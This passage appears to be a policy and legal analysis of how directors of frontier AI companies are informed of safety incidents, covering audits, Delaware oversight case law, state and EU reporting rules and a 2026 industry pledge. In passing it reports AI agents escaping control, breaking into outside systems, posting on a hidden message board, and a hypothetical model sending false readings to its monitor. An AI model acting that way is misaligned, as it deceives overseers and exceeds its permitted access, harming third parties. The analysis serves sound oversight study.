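Schuett names three weaknesses of internal audit. First, audits cause friction and may delay a release. He thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in OpenAI's risk assessment of GPT-4, and that repeating the work could have taken weeks or months. Second, few people know both auditing and AI. Third, executives often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. Gomez and colleagues favour a team led by an internal head of audit and supported by outside specialists, which would help with the shortage of skills. The best protection against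 informal pressure is probably for the directors themselves to decide the head of audit's pay and dismissal.

### A safety officer with private access to directors

A head of safety can tell directors about a problem while there is still time to act, whereas an auditor usually examines what has already happened. The head of safety also knows which risks the executives disagreed about. A private meeting with the directors matters because a subordinate is unlikely to contradict the chief executive when both are in the room.

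The officer is still part of management, and the chief executive usually controls the officer's pay, budget and prospects. A chief executive can pressure even a senior colleague into keeping concerns from the board, as Altman reportedly did with Mira Murati. The officer may also have approved the decision that went wrong.

Directors can make it easier for the officer to reach them by holding a private session with the officer at every regular meeting. If they hold one only when the officer asks, the chief executive will know from the request that something is wrong. Directors could also require their consent before anyone dismisses the officer. Neither step would help much if the officer agreed with the chief executive about everything, so this channel works best alongside one that ordinary staff can use.

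### Outside investigators hired by the board

Outside investigators have no career inside the company to protect. They are most useful when the directors already know that something happened but do not trust management's explanation. The directors should choose the investigators, set the questions and receive the full report before executives can edit it.

An investigation's terms can matter as much as the investigators' skill. METR's investigation at OpenAI, for example, could not establish who had failed to pass on a warning because its terms were too narrow. A board that wants to know why it learned of an incident late has to include that question in the terms. Investigators also rely on the company's records, so they may be unable to establish what happened if messages were deleted or logs were never kept.

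All four companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's questions on this subject (OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) said their whistleblowing functions could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. If these self-reported answers are accurate, these functions can investigate an executive without another executive's consent, though the board might still not see the result. Some laws require outside audits, but these investigations happen only if somebody inside the company decides to start one.

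### Undermining managers, leaking secrets and producing noise

Patel put the first objection to Aschenbrenner, saying that someone defending OpenAI might say Aschenbrenner had gone outside the normal chain of command. The objection has some merit, because a manager whose staff take every disagreement to a director will struggle to manage, and an engineer may not know why an executive accepted a risk. OpenAI argues similarly in its policy that safety concerns often need a lot of context and are best discussed in the course of ordinary work.

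Patel also found it odd to treat the board as an outsider, since the board's job was to make sure OpenAI followed its mission. Directors can respect both points by listening to the employee, asking management for its side unless the delay would be dangerous, and giving orders only through the chief executive. If the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring in 2026 had copied the SSC into their emails, they would not have overruled anyone, but the committee could have considered whether it agreed with putting the release schedule first.

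The worry about secrets is weaker for a channel that ends with the board, because directors already handle confidential plans. The leak that OpenAI alleged against Aschenbrenner involved outside researchers, not the memo to directors. Saunders does recognise that someone might put unrelated trade secrets into a whistleblowing form in the hope of leaking them. For auditors, Gomez and colleagues suggest different levels of access, secure rooms for viewing material, and limits on how long and how quickly an auditor can read it. A working internal channel may also prevent leaks, because people who can reach the directors have less reason to contact a reporter.

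A board can deal with most of the noise in employees' safety reports by having enough staff to sort them. If a company has 5,000 employees and one in 50 raises a safety concern each year, the board would receive 100 reports a year, or about two a week. Some will be mistaken, and some will be complaints about a manager. One or two people could read them all, send the personal disputes to human resources and group the rest by cause, provided that they work for the board.

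## When company law holds directors responsible for not knowing

A hotline or an audit team helps only if the directors want to hear bad news. OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and Delaware law requires their directors to try to find out about serious risks. Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 ruling about a health-care company. Shareholders can sue directors who breach it, but they seldom win.

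### The two parts of the duty

Directors breach the duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that reports the company's central risks to the board, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore its warnings.

Suppose a company's AI agents keep using old passwords to enter customers' systems. The directors may have breached the first part of the duty if they never arranged to hear about what the agents do, and the second if they read three reports about the passwords and knowingly did nothing.

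Delaware's Supreme Court ruled in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) that the duty requires directors, at a minimum, to "try". It does not require them to know everything, or the system to work well.

### Why shareholders seldom win

Delaware judges have repeatedly called a claim of failed oversight "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. The main difficulty is that shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Even gross negligence is not enough. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) explains that Delaware companies routinely adopt charter clauses that free directors from personal liability for carelessness. These clauses cannot excuse disloyalty, and the courts treat bad faith as a form of disloyalty, so directors can still be personally liable for it.

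The claim also belongs to the company, because the company lost the money. Its board normally decides whether to sue. Shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf (a derivative suit) must first show that a majority of the directors could not decide fairly, for instance because they might be liable themselves.

Shareholders have to show all this before they can question witnesses or demand the other side's files. They can ask to inspect the company's books and records, and a 2025 ruling confirmed that they must rely on those alone at this stage, according to *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (Today's General Counsel, 2025). Hardly any case gets past this stage. Yehonatan Shiman wrote on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog that a claim against Meta's leaders in July 2025, which ended in a settlement, was perhaps the first Caremark claim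 involving a public company's director to reach trial.

### Marchand v. Barnhill: an ice-cream maker's board

Blue Bell Creameries made almost nothing but ice cream. In early 2015 its products caused an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, and three people died. Blue Bell recalled all its products, stopped production and laid off more than a third of its workers. It then ran short of cash and had to accept an investment that diluted its shareholders' stakes, and one shareholder sued.

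Inspectors had been finding hygiene problems since 2009, and management received five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. The board's 2014 minutes, which the shareholder obtained, did not mention listeria but recorded an executive's report that an outside sanitation audit "went well". On 19 February 2015, six days after Texas officials told Blue Bell about listeria in its samples, the directors met but did not discuss it. They first discussed it about a week later, after a limited recall had begun, and then left the response to management.

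Strine gave weight to the fact that the board had no committee responsible for food safety, no regular time for the subject on its agenda, and no rule requiring management to send it safety reports. The directors replied that Blue Bell had safety manuals, paid for audits and faced regular government inspections, and that executives often briefed them on operations. Strine answered that these facts showed only what management had done. He added that executives mention operations at nearly every board meeting of every company, so the duty would mean nothing if such briefings were enough to meet it.

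The court reversed the dismissal and allowed the suit to continue. At that stage, judges assume a plaintiff's well-supported allegations are true, so the ruling did not find the directors liable.

### Boeing before and after the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, flight software called MCAS pushed the nose down because of a reading from a single faulty sensor.

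According to *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), none of the five standing committees of Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk in general, but it never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX between the start of the plane's development and its grounding in 2019. Employees' safety complaints went to an internal review group that had no link to the board, and although some complaints reached senior managers, none reached the directors.

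The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, first wrote to the directors about the October crash a week after it happened and told them the aircraft was safe. The board first held a call about it on 23 November. Attendance was optional, and nobody kept minutes. The agenda for the December meeting allowed five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February the board decided to put off any investigation, and the second crash happened less than a month later.

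Judge Zurn found that the shareholders had a case under both parts of the duty. Nothing had required management to report on safety, so Muilenburg decided what to tell the directors, and he reassured them. The first crash was in the newspapers, so the directors could learn of it without an internal reporting system, but they accepted his word without asking for evidence.

The evidence of bad faith came partly from the directors' own words. After the second crash, director Arthur Collins proposed spending a whole board meeting on quality, and recalled that another company where he had been a director began every board meeting with product safety. Another director, David Calhoun, allegedly told the press that the board had met "very, very quickly" after the first crash, but it had not. Zurn inferred that the directors knew what they should have been doing.

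In September 2021 Zurn let the claims against the directors proceed but dismissed those against the officers, because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unable to pursue them itself. The parties then settled, without any court finding the directors liable. Boeing received $237.5 million and agreed to reforms, including a board committee on aerospace safety.

A second case tested those reforms. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet, causing minor injuries. Factory workers had removed four bolts to make a repair and had not put them back or recorded their removal. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026) describes the shareholders' theory that a company that fails again after promising reforms deserves stricter treatment. Zurn (2026) dismissed the suit in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*.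 The table compares the three boards.

| | Blue Bell before the 2015 outbreak | Boeing before April 2019 | Boeing from 2022 to early 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee for safety | None | None | Aerospace Safety Committee, which met at least 23 times in two and a half years |
| Safety on the board's agenda | No regular time | No regular time | Every meeting |
| Duty of management to report | None | None | Notice of significant incidents, with a target of 24 hours or as soon as practicable |
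| First board-level discussion | Two days after the first recall | 25 days after the first crash, on an optional call | Within a day of the blowout |
| Result | Suit allowed to continue (2019) | Suit allowed to continue (2021), then settled | Suit dismissed (2026) |

The shareholders in the second case argued that dozens of board reports on supplier defects, inexperienced workers and poor record-keeping were warnings the directors had ignored. Zurn thought that the reports showed directors doing their work and that many were unrelated to the missing bolts. Yim, Cohen and Weiden, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, read the ruling as narrowing the duty. But the ruling is fairly consistent with the earlier cases, because both of the boards that lost had made almost no effort to hear about safety.

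### The duty of executives to report upward

A board's reporting system depends on executives to supply it with information. In January 2023, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that officers have an oversight duty, which Delaware courts had previously expressly recognised only for directors. Latham & Watkins' *Delaware Chancery Court Extends Oversight Duties to Non Director Corporate Officers* explains that officers must report upward any credible warnings of possible lawbreaking in their own areas of responsibility.

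Under this ruling, if a head of security at an AI company learns that test agents have entered strangers' computers and deliberately hides it from everyone above them, shareholders could argue that the officer breached a duty to the company. They would need to show bad faith, so an engineer's or executive's honest mistake about how serious an alert was would not be enough.

Enforcement is weak, however. On 1 March 2023 the same court found that McDonald's directors had not acted in bad faith, according to JD Supra. It then dismissed the suit, including the claims against former officers, because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unfit to decide whether to sue (Simpson Thacher, *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds*, 2023). So if executives keep information from a board, the board usually decides whether to sue them.

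### How the test might apply to AI companies

Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis wrote in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (May 2026) that no Delaware court had yet decided a Caremark claim about AI risk. Any account of how Caremark applies to AI companies is therefore a prediction.

Model safety looks like a central risk for OpenAI and Anthropic because they sell little besides AI models and products built on them, much as Blue Bell sold little besides ice cream. Customers who give an agent access to their systems also need to trust it. The argument is weaker for a company like Alphabet, where AI models are one of many businesses.

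Directors' liability also depends on the type of risk. Delaware judges give directors wide freedom over business risks but no freedom to break the law. In the second Boeing case, Zurn cited a 2022 ruling that a company's efforts to prevent crimes against it by outsiders are a business matter, unless a law sets the standard. Under that ruling, the theft of a model by hackers would probably count as a business risk. When a company's own agents break into other people's computers, the company is the intruder, which looks much more like a question of obeying the law. New AI safety statutes should strengthen claims against directors in such cases, because they create specific rules that a company can violate.

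Having a safety committee would probably protect its members under the first part of the duty, even if the committee received no incident reports. Strine observed that shareholders usually lose when the board has a relevant committee, a rule requiring reports on the risk, or outside monitors. The failed suits he listed include one in which General Motors' shareholders only wanted a better system and one in which management deliberately hid misconduct from the audit committee. OpenAI's SSC receives briefings on safety evaluations, so a suit against its members complaining that nobody told the committee about the agents' message board would probably fail.

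Shareholders would have a good reply based on the first Boeing case, where the audit committee existed but monitored financial risk. They could argue that a committee briefed on releases is similarly not monitoring escaped agents, and that incident reports sent only when executives choose are not a reporting system. A rule on prompt notice like the one Boeing later adopted would put directors in a much safer position, but OpenAI's published commitments contain no equivalent.

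Pierluigi Matera's post *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) notes that companies increasingly use AI to monitor compliance and detect anomalies. Anthropic, for example, used Claude to review millions of test records for break-ins. Directors are probably safe from liability if they rely in good faith on an imperfect monitor, but less so if they learn that it misses escapes and deliberately ask nothing further.

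Since July 2026, OpenAI's directors have also had a warning in the Hugging Face breach. Like Boeing's first crash, it was in the news, so no director can plausibly claim not to have heard of it. Unlike Boeing's board, the SSC was overseeing a review within days, by OpenAI's account. If a similar breach followed while the directors knew that essential repairs had stopped, they would face a real risk of liability under the second part of the duty. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) stresses that the ignored warning must closely match the later harm.

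### Who can sue

The Caremark duty protects the company and its shareholders. Neither Hugging Face nor a member of the public could use it against OpenAI's directors. It also does little about near misses, because shareholders have no loss to recover when an event costs the company nothing.

At public benefit corporations such as OpenAI's business and Anthropic, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance between profit and public mission. Delaware's statute requires them to hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. This minimum probably does not apply to a Caremark claim, which rests on the ordinary duty of loyalty. But shareholders must normally have owned shares when the events they are suing over happened. People who first bought Anthropic's shares after its November 2026 listing therefore could not sue over break-ins from earlier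 that year.

The OpenAI Foundation, which holds shares in the company, is one possible plaintiff. It also formally appoints the company's entire board (Verfassungsblog 2026), so it could replace directors who perform poorly without going to court. But because the two boards overlap, most of the Foundation's directors would in practice be acting against themselves.

The Foundation has no shareholders. Its directors owe duties to a charitable purpose, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California are the main people who can enforce them. Elon Musk tried to enforce them as a private citizen, but his lawsuit failed. He had also asked for Altman to be removed from the company's leadership and board, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Seeks Ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman as Trial Looms* (2026). An attorney general has better tools, including subpoenas, but may prefer to spend a limited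 budget on something else.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are not directors of Anthropic, so the Caremark duty does not apply to them directly. Their duties come from trust law and the trust agreement, which is unpublished, so it is unclear whether they must ask about incidents. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the company could enforce the agreement, as could groups of stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough, though these are largely the people the trust exists to restrain.

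### Lawsuits after the 2026 incidents

As of early December 2026, no shareholder appears to have sued OpenAI's directors over the incidents. Someone may have asked to inspect the company's records, but such a request would not necessarily become public.

The known suits use laws other than company law. California sued OpenAI's Foundation and company in November, as ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair-competition and nuisance law. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about. These are one side's allegations, but if they are accurate, the directors ought to ask whether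 management has given them a full list of incidents.

Four advocacy groups also sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business that month. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for court orders against the companies and does not rely on directors' duties to shareholders. In the case closest to a Caremark claim, Alphabet's shareholders accuse its board of ignoring warnings about AI, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*, but the warnings are about copyright and biometric data.

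### Paper systems and missing records

A common objection is that the duty rewards paperwork. The second Boeing case gives this some support, because the directors had a good reporting system while the factory was in poor shape. After the blowout, a regulator's audit found 97 alleged failures to follow the rules. An AI company's board could likewise set up a committee, schedule quarterly slide presentations and be fairly safe from shareholder lawsuits, even if the slides left out the escapes that worried its engineers.

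The duty does set a low standard, but slides calling safety an "enduring value" were not enough to protect Boeing's first board. A system that produces real reports also makes the second part of the duty harder to escape, because directors who have read a clear warning cannot say they did not know.

A more troubling objection is that if knowledge creates liability, directors may prefer to hear bad news by telephone and write nothing down. Collins's email urged his colleagues to take safety more seriously, and it became evidence against them. A cautious lawyer might well wrongly conclude that directors should not put such concerns in writing.

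Leaving things out of the records is also risky, however. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) points out that when Boeing's documents lacked evidence that would have helped the directors, the court assumed there was none. In the 2026 ruling, Zurn refused to let shareholders use thorough reporting as proof of disloyalty, which removes one reason for directors to keep reports thin. Delaware also changed its law in 2025 so that shareholders can usually inspect only formal documents, such as minutes and board papers. Candid emails are therefore somewhat safer to write, and minutes matter more. Directors who have just heard about an escaped agent would be sensible to record what they asked, what management answered and when they expect to hear again.

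## What AI laws and public commitments require boards to be told

Company law leaves directors largely free to decide which reports they want. AI laws are more specific and set reporting deadlines of days or hours, but almost all of these deadlines are for reports to governments. A regulator can issue a warning or a fine, but directors can have management stop a test the same day, so boards need to be told too.

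The table covers the main rules on reporting incidents. Its last row covers the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary pledge that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

| Instrument | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | Role for the board | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | A serious incident, such as a death, a serious security breach or disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Oversees risk management and hears whether it is adequate | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
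| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to an authority such as the police if people are in imminent danger | None in the incident rule | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | None in the incident rule | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
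| Joint Commitment | No specific event | A committee of the company's own board | None | Receives reports and ensures that problems are fixed | None |

Only the European rules and the pledge give the board a role, and neither sets a deadline for telling the board about an incident. SB 53 separately requires quarterly reports to directors, but these cover concerns that employees raise through an internal process.

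### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed all of it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, though the Act still applies to it.

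The safety chapter divides responsibility for the most serious risks into four jobs and suggests who should do each:

- *Oversight* means checking how the company assesses and reduces its risks. It goes to a board committee or another suitable independent body.
- *Ownership* means managing the risks, including the response to serious incidents. It goes to executives who run activities such as research or product development.
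- *Support and monitoring* goes to an executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer.
- *Assurance* means telling the oversight body whether the company's risk management is adequate. It goes to someone like the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate.

This is close to the Three Lines Model, and it gives directors a source of information besides the executives who run the risky work. But those executives are responsible for responding to incidents, and assurance covers whether the company's processes are adequate. None of the four jobs expressly includes telling the oversight body that something has gone wrong. An auditor could report in March that the incident procedures were sound, and executives could deal with a break-in in April without telling the directors. In its European framework, OpenAI promises to tell its Irish subsidiary's board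 about changes to the framework but not about incidents, which seems compatible with the Code.

The Code allows the oversight body to be a suitably independent council instead of a board. Google DeepMind's councils would probably not qualify, since their members answer to the executives.

The Code is much more specific about what developers must report to the authorities. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. If executives had to send the board the same reports on the same days, directors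 would be well informed about serious incidents, with almost no extra work.

### The state laws in California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 counts four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
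- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

This list helps explain why California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below the $1 billion that would have made it a catastrophe. Officials presumably did not think the fourth category applied either.

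Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. These summaries could be very useful to directors because they cover the period before a release, but SB 53 does not require companies to give directors a copy.

A company can still use the law to create an enforceable duty to inform its own board. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes their internal governance, and the state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. If a company's framework said that management would tell the safety committee about any escaped agent within 24 hours, the state could fine it up to $1 million for missing that deadline. The risk of a fine also gives cautious lawyers a reason to leave such promises out.

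New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's definition of an incident but allows companies only 72 hours to report one. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 was considerably broader. It covered events that gave clear evidence of a higher risk of disaster even if nobody was hurt, such as a critical failure of the company's controls. The governor negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

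Illinois's SB 315 is similar to the other two state laws but adds a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor who examines whether a company follows its safety framework could find skipped reviews and late tests that no incident rule would require the company to report. But a yearly audit is too slow to warn a board about an incident. Directors should ask for the auditor's full report, because with only a summary by management they would still be relying on management's account.

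### How a company can report on time without telling its board

Suppose that on Monday 5 April 2027, engineers confirm that a model in everyday use has been sending false readings to its monitoring software, in a way that clearly makes a catastrophe more likely. A company lawyer reports this to New York on Thursday 8 April and to California by the 20 April deadline. If nobody tells the directors before their next meeting on 17 June, they will find out ten weeks after New York did, even though the company met both states' deadlines.

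Most company lawyers would surely call the board's chair before writing to a state about a possible catastrophe. A lawyer is more likely to report to the state first when the case is borderline and the report is only a precaution. Everyone involved is also busy in the first 72 hours with a legal deadline that carries a fine, while an executive faces no consequences for waiting until the following week to call the directors.

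A board could close most of this gap by ordering the company to send its safety committee a copy of every incident report on the day it sends the report to a government. The order would be easy to follow and check. The committee would still not learn of events that the law does not require companies to report, which include most of the events of 2026.

External deadlines also depend on the same staff noticing an event and classifying it correctly. If the Hugging Face breach counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, and OpenAI first learned of its involvement on 20 July, the EU's five-day deadline for its report fell on 25 July, 60 days after staff first saw the agents' message board. The deadline would not have made anyone at OpenAI pass on the warning signs sooner, because nobody had yet connected them to a reportable incident.

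The penalties do little to change this. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of the $500 million in annual revenue at which a company counts as a large developer in California, and the biggest companies earn many times more. The EU's maximum fine is far larger, at €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. But neither the state fines nor the EU's are specifically for failing to tell the board about an incident.

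### Whether near misses count

These laws mostly don't cover near misses. Under the Code, a developer reporting a serious incident should include any related patterns it has found, such as data on near misses. The AI Office might therefore not learn about a series of near misses until the developer reports the serious incident that followed them.

California's fourth category covers one narrow kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer but hurts no one. An agent that broke out of a test environment and was stopped by a locked server would probably not qualify unless it had also deceived the developer. An engineer's failure to switch on a monitor would not qualify either.

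Governments have a fair reason to set the reporting threshold high, because an office that received thousands of minor reports from every developer might miss the important ones. A board oversees only one company, so it can use a much lower threshold. Directors who adopt the legal definition of an incident will miss a lot that they have time to hear about.

### What the Joint Commitment asks for

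President Trump signed the Joint Commitment on 29 September 2026 with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, which makes AI chips and also releases models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and xAI's founder, Elon Musk, also signed. Microsoft did not. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had started thinking about the idea only the week before, at a state dinner. That may be why the document is so short. It has two pages, one of them for signatures, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

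webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out most of the text. Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, and ensure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work and that the company fixes any problems.
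3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls and monitoring work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the people in the first three layers, receives their reports, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

The fourth layer is unusual because it is a promise to inform directors rather than a government. News reports tended to describe it more narrowly than the text does. For example, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the committee would evaluate reports from internal and external auditors. Under the text, the committee also receives reports from "the teams operating the controls".

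Those teams are often the first to see an incident, and they work between audits as well as during them. Read literally, the pledge therefore gives engineers a way to report directly to directors, which is more than OpenAI's published frameworks provide. It also covers more than disasters, because the committee must ensure that the company fixes "any issues" that come to light, and that includes a monitor that fails for six hours without causing harm.

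The pledge does not specify what the reports must contain or how often the committee should get them. A company could satisfy the wording with a quarterly chart of how many alerts its monitors raised, without saying what caused them. An executive could also edit the team's report before it reached the directors. The pledge covers incidents between audits only by providing a way to report them.

OpenAI employees emailed executives to warn them about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face breach. If the people who ran OpenAI's monitoring had been reporting to a board committee at the time, the concern would have belonged in their next report, whatever the executives thought of it. Monthly reports might well have reached the directors before the breach, while a yearly report could easily have come after it.

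### Who chooses the auditor, and what follows a bad report

According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each signatory promises to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The company chooses the auditor, and the text does not reserve that choice for the board committee, so the head of safety or even the chief executive could make it.

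Financial auditing once had a similar weakness. Since the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, the audit committee of a company listed in the United States has had to appoint, pay and oversee the firm that audits its accounts. The reasoning was that auditors have a reason not to annoy a chief executive if doing so could lose them the client. The six companies are free to give their committees the same power over safety auditors.

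The pledge also sets no standard for who counts as an auditor or what an audit must cover. In an opinion article for Fortune, Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" (Desai 2026, in *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells AI assessments and would probably gain from a rule requiring auditors to be accredited, but the question is a good one. The narrow terms of METR's investigation at OpenAI already showed how much an outside review depends on what the reviewer may examine.

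If the auditor finds that a company's controls do not work, the pledge requires the committee to ensure that the company fixes them, but sets no deadline. It does not require the company to pause the model, tell the government or publish the finding, and it gives the committee no new power to enforce the fixes. The consequences of a bad report could therefore differ greatly between companies. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release, whereas a committee at Meta would have to persuade Zuckerberg, who can replace its members.

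### What the signatories have done since

The pledge originally had no dates. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that Trump said about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and that the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter in October. On 3 December the task force met the companies and agreed on deadlines, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

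By 31 December 2026, each company is to have:

- formed its internal team
- hired an outside auditor
- announced a timetable for its technical controls

By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of its board committee.

The committee's deadline is the least firm, because the companies only "will aim to" hold the meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, whereas they agreed outright to hire the auditor. The meeting's subject is also narrower than the committee's role in the September text. The committee is to review the company's "compliance with the Accord", which it could do by confirming that a team exists and that an auditor has signed a contract.

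The directors are unlikely to have any audit results by then. A company that hires its auditor on 31 December will have 31 days before the committee's target date, and its minimum standards may not be in place until the day of the meeting. An auditor can hardly assess controls against a standard the company has not adopted. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The committee could still use its first meeting to decide which incidents it wants to hear about and how soon.

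As of 6 December 2026, none of the six companies appears to have announced a new board committee to carry out the pledge, or publicly named an existing one for the purpose. Several have a committee that could take on the job:

- OpenAI has the SSC, which it set up two years before the pledge. But the SSC belongs to the Foundation's board, not the company's, and most of its probable members also sit on the company's board. Whether that counts as "independent" depends on a definition that the pledge lacks.
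- Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot fill the role, because the trustees are not directors. As a newly listed company, Anthropic needs an audit committee of independent directors anyway, and it could add AI controls to that committee's work.
- Alphabet and Meta have audit committees that already deal with risk in general. Using them would be quick, but AI incidents would have to compete for time with accounts, lawsuits and privacy.

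Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, have published less than the other companies about how their directors oversee AI safety, so even naming the members of the committee responsible would be informative.

### The case for the pledge and the case against it

The best argument for the pledge is that the realistic alternative in September was probably no federal commitment at all, since Trump opposes new AI safety rules and Congress had not agreed on any. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the pledge only "a start", Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, and Zuckerberg used nearly the same words. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the pledge balances regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety.

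Before September, the six competitors had made no common promise that anyone could hold them to. They then accepted the principle that outside directors should hear from the people who run the controls, and within about ten weeks they had dates for putting it into practice. On 1 February 2027, a journalist or a shareholder can ask each company whether its committee met, who was on it and who attended.

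David Sacks, a Trump adviser, went further, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. That seems premature because, as Rugaber and colleagues point out, the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. OpenAI could probably meet much of the fourth layer by pointing to the SSC, which it had throughout the incidents of 2026.

Critics mostly object that the pledge is vague and that nobody can enforce it. The text does leave "robust", "independent" and "issues" for each company to define. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found that the White House had announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump instead called the pledge "morally binding". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the year's break-ins. Alex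 Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

Companies sometimes abandon voluntary promises when keeping them becomes burdensome. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally, a promise far more precise than anything in the Joint Commitment. An outside audit that delayed a major release by two months would test the Joint Commitment much more than hiring an auditor by December 31.

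The pledge may be slightly more enforceable than its critics suggest. A company that falsely tells the public it has an independent auditor could face a consumer-protection claim for deceiving customers, and California is already using its unfair-competition law against OpenAI. Such a claim would be much weaker against a company that hired a friendly auditor and held a brief committee meeting, because the pledge sets no standard that the company could be shown to have missed. Duball also notes that Trump left the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer-protection law, off his list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

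The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. A legislature that did so would need to list the events a board committee must be told about, set a deadline in hours for reporting the worst of them, and let the committee choose the auditor. Illinois's audits will begin in 2028, so the six companies have at least a year to find out how much an outside auditor can tell their directors.
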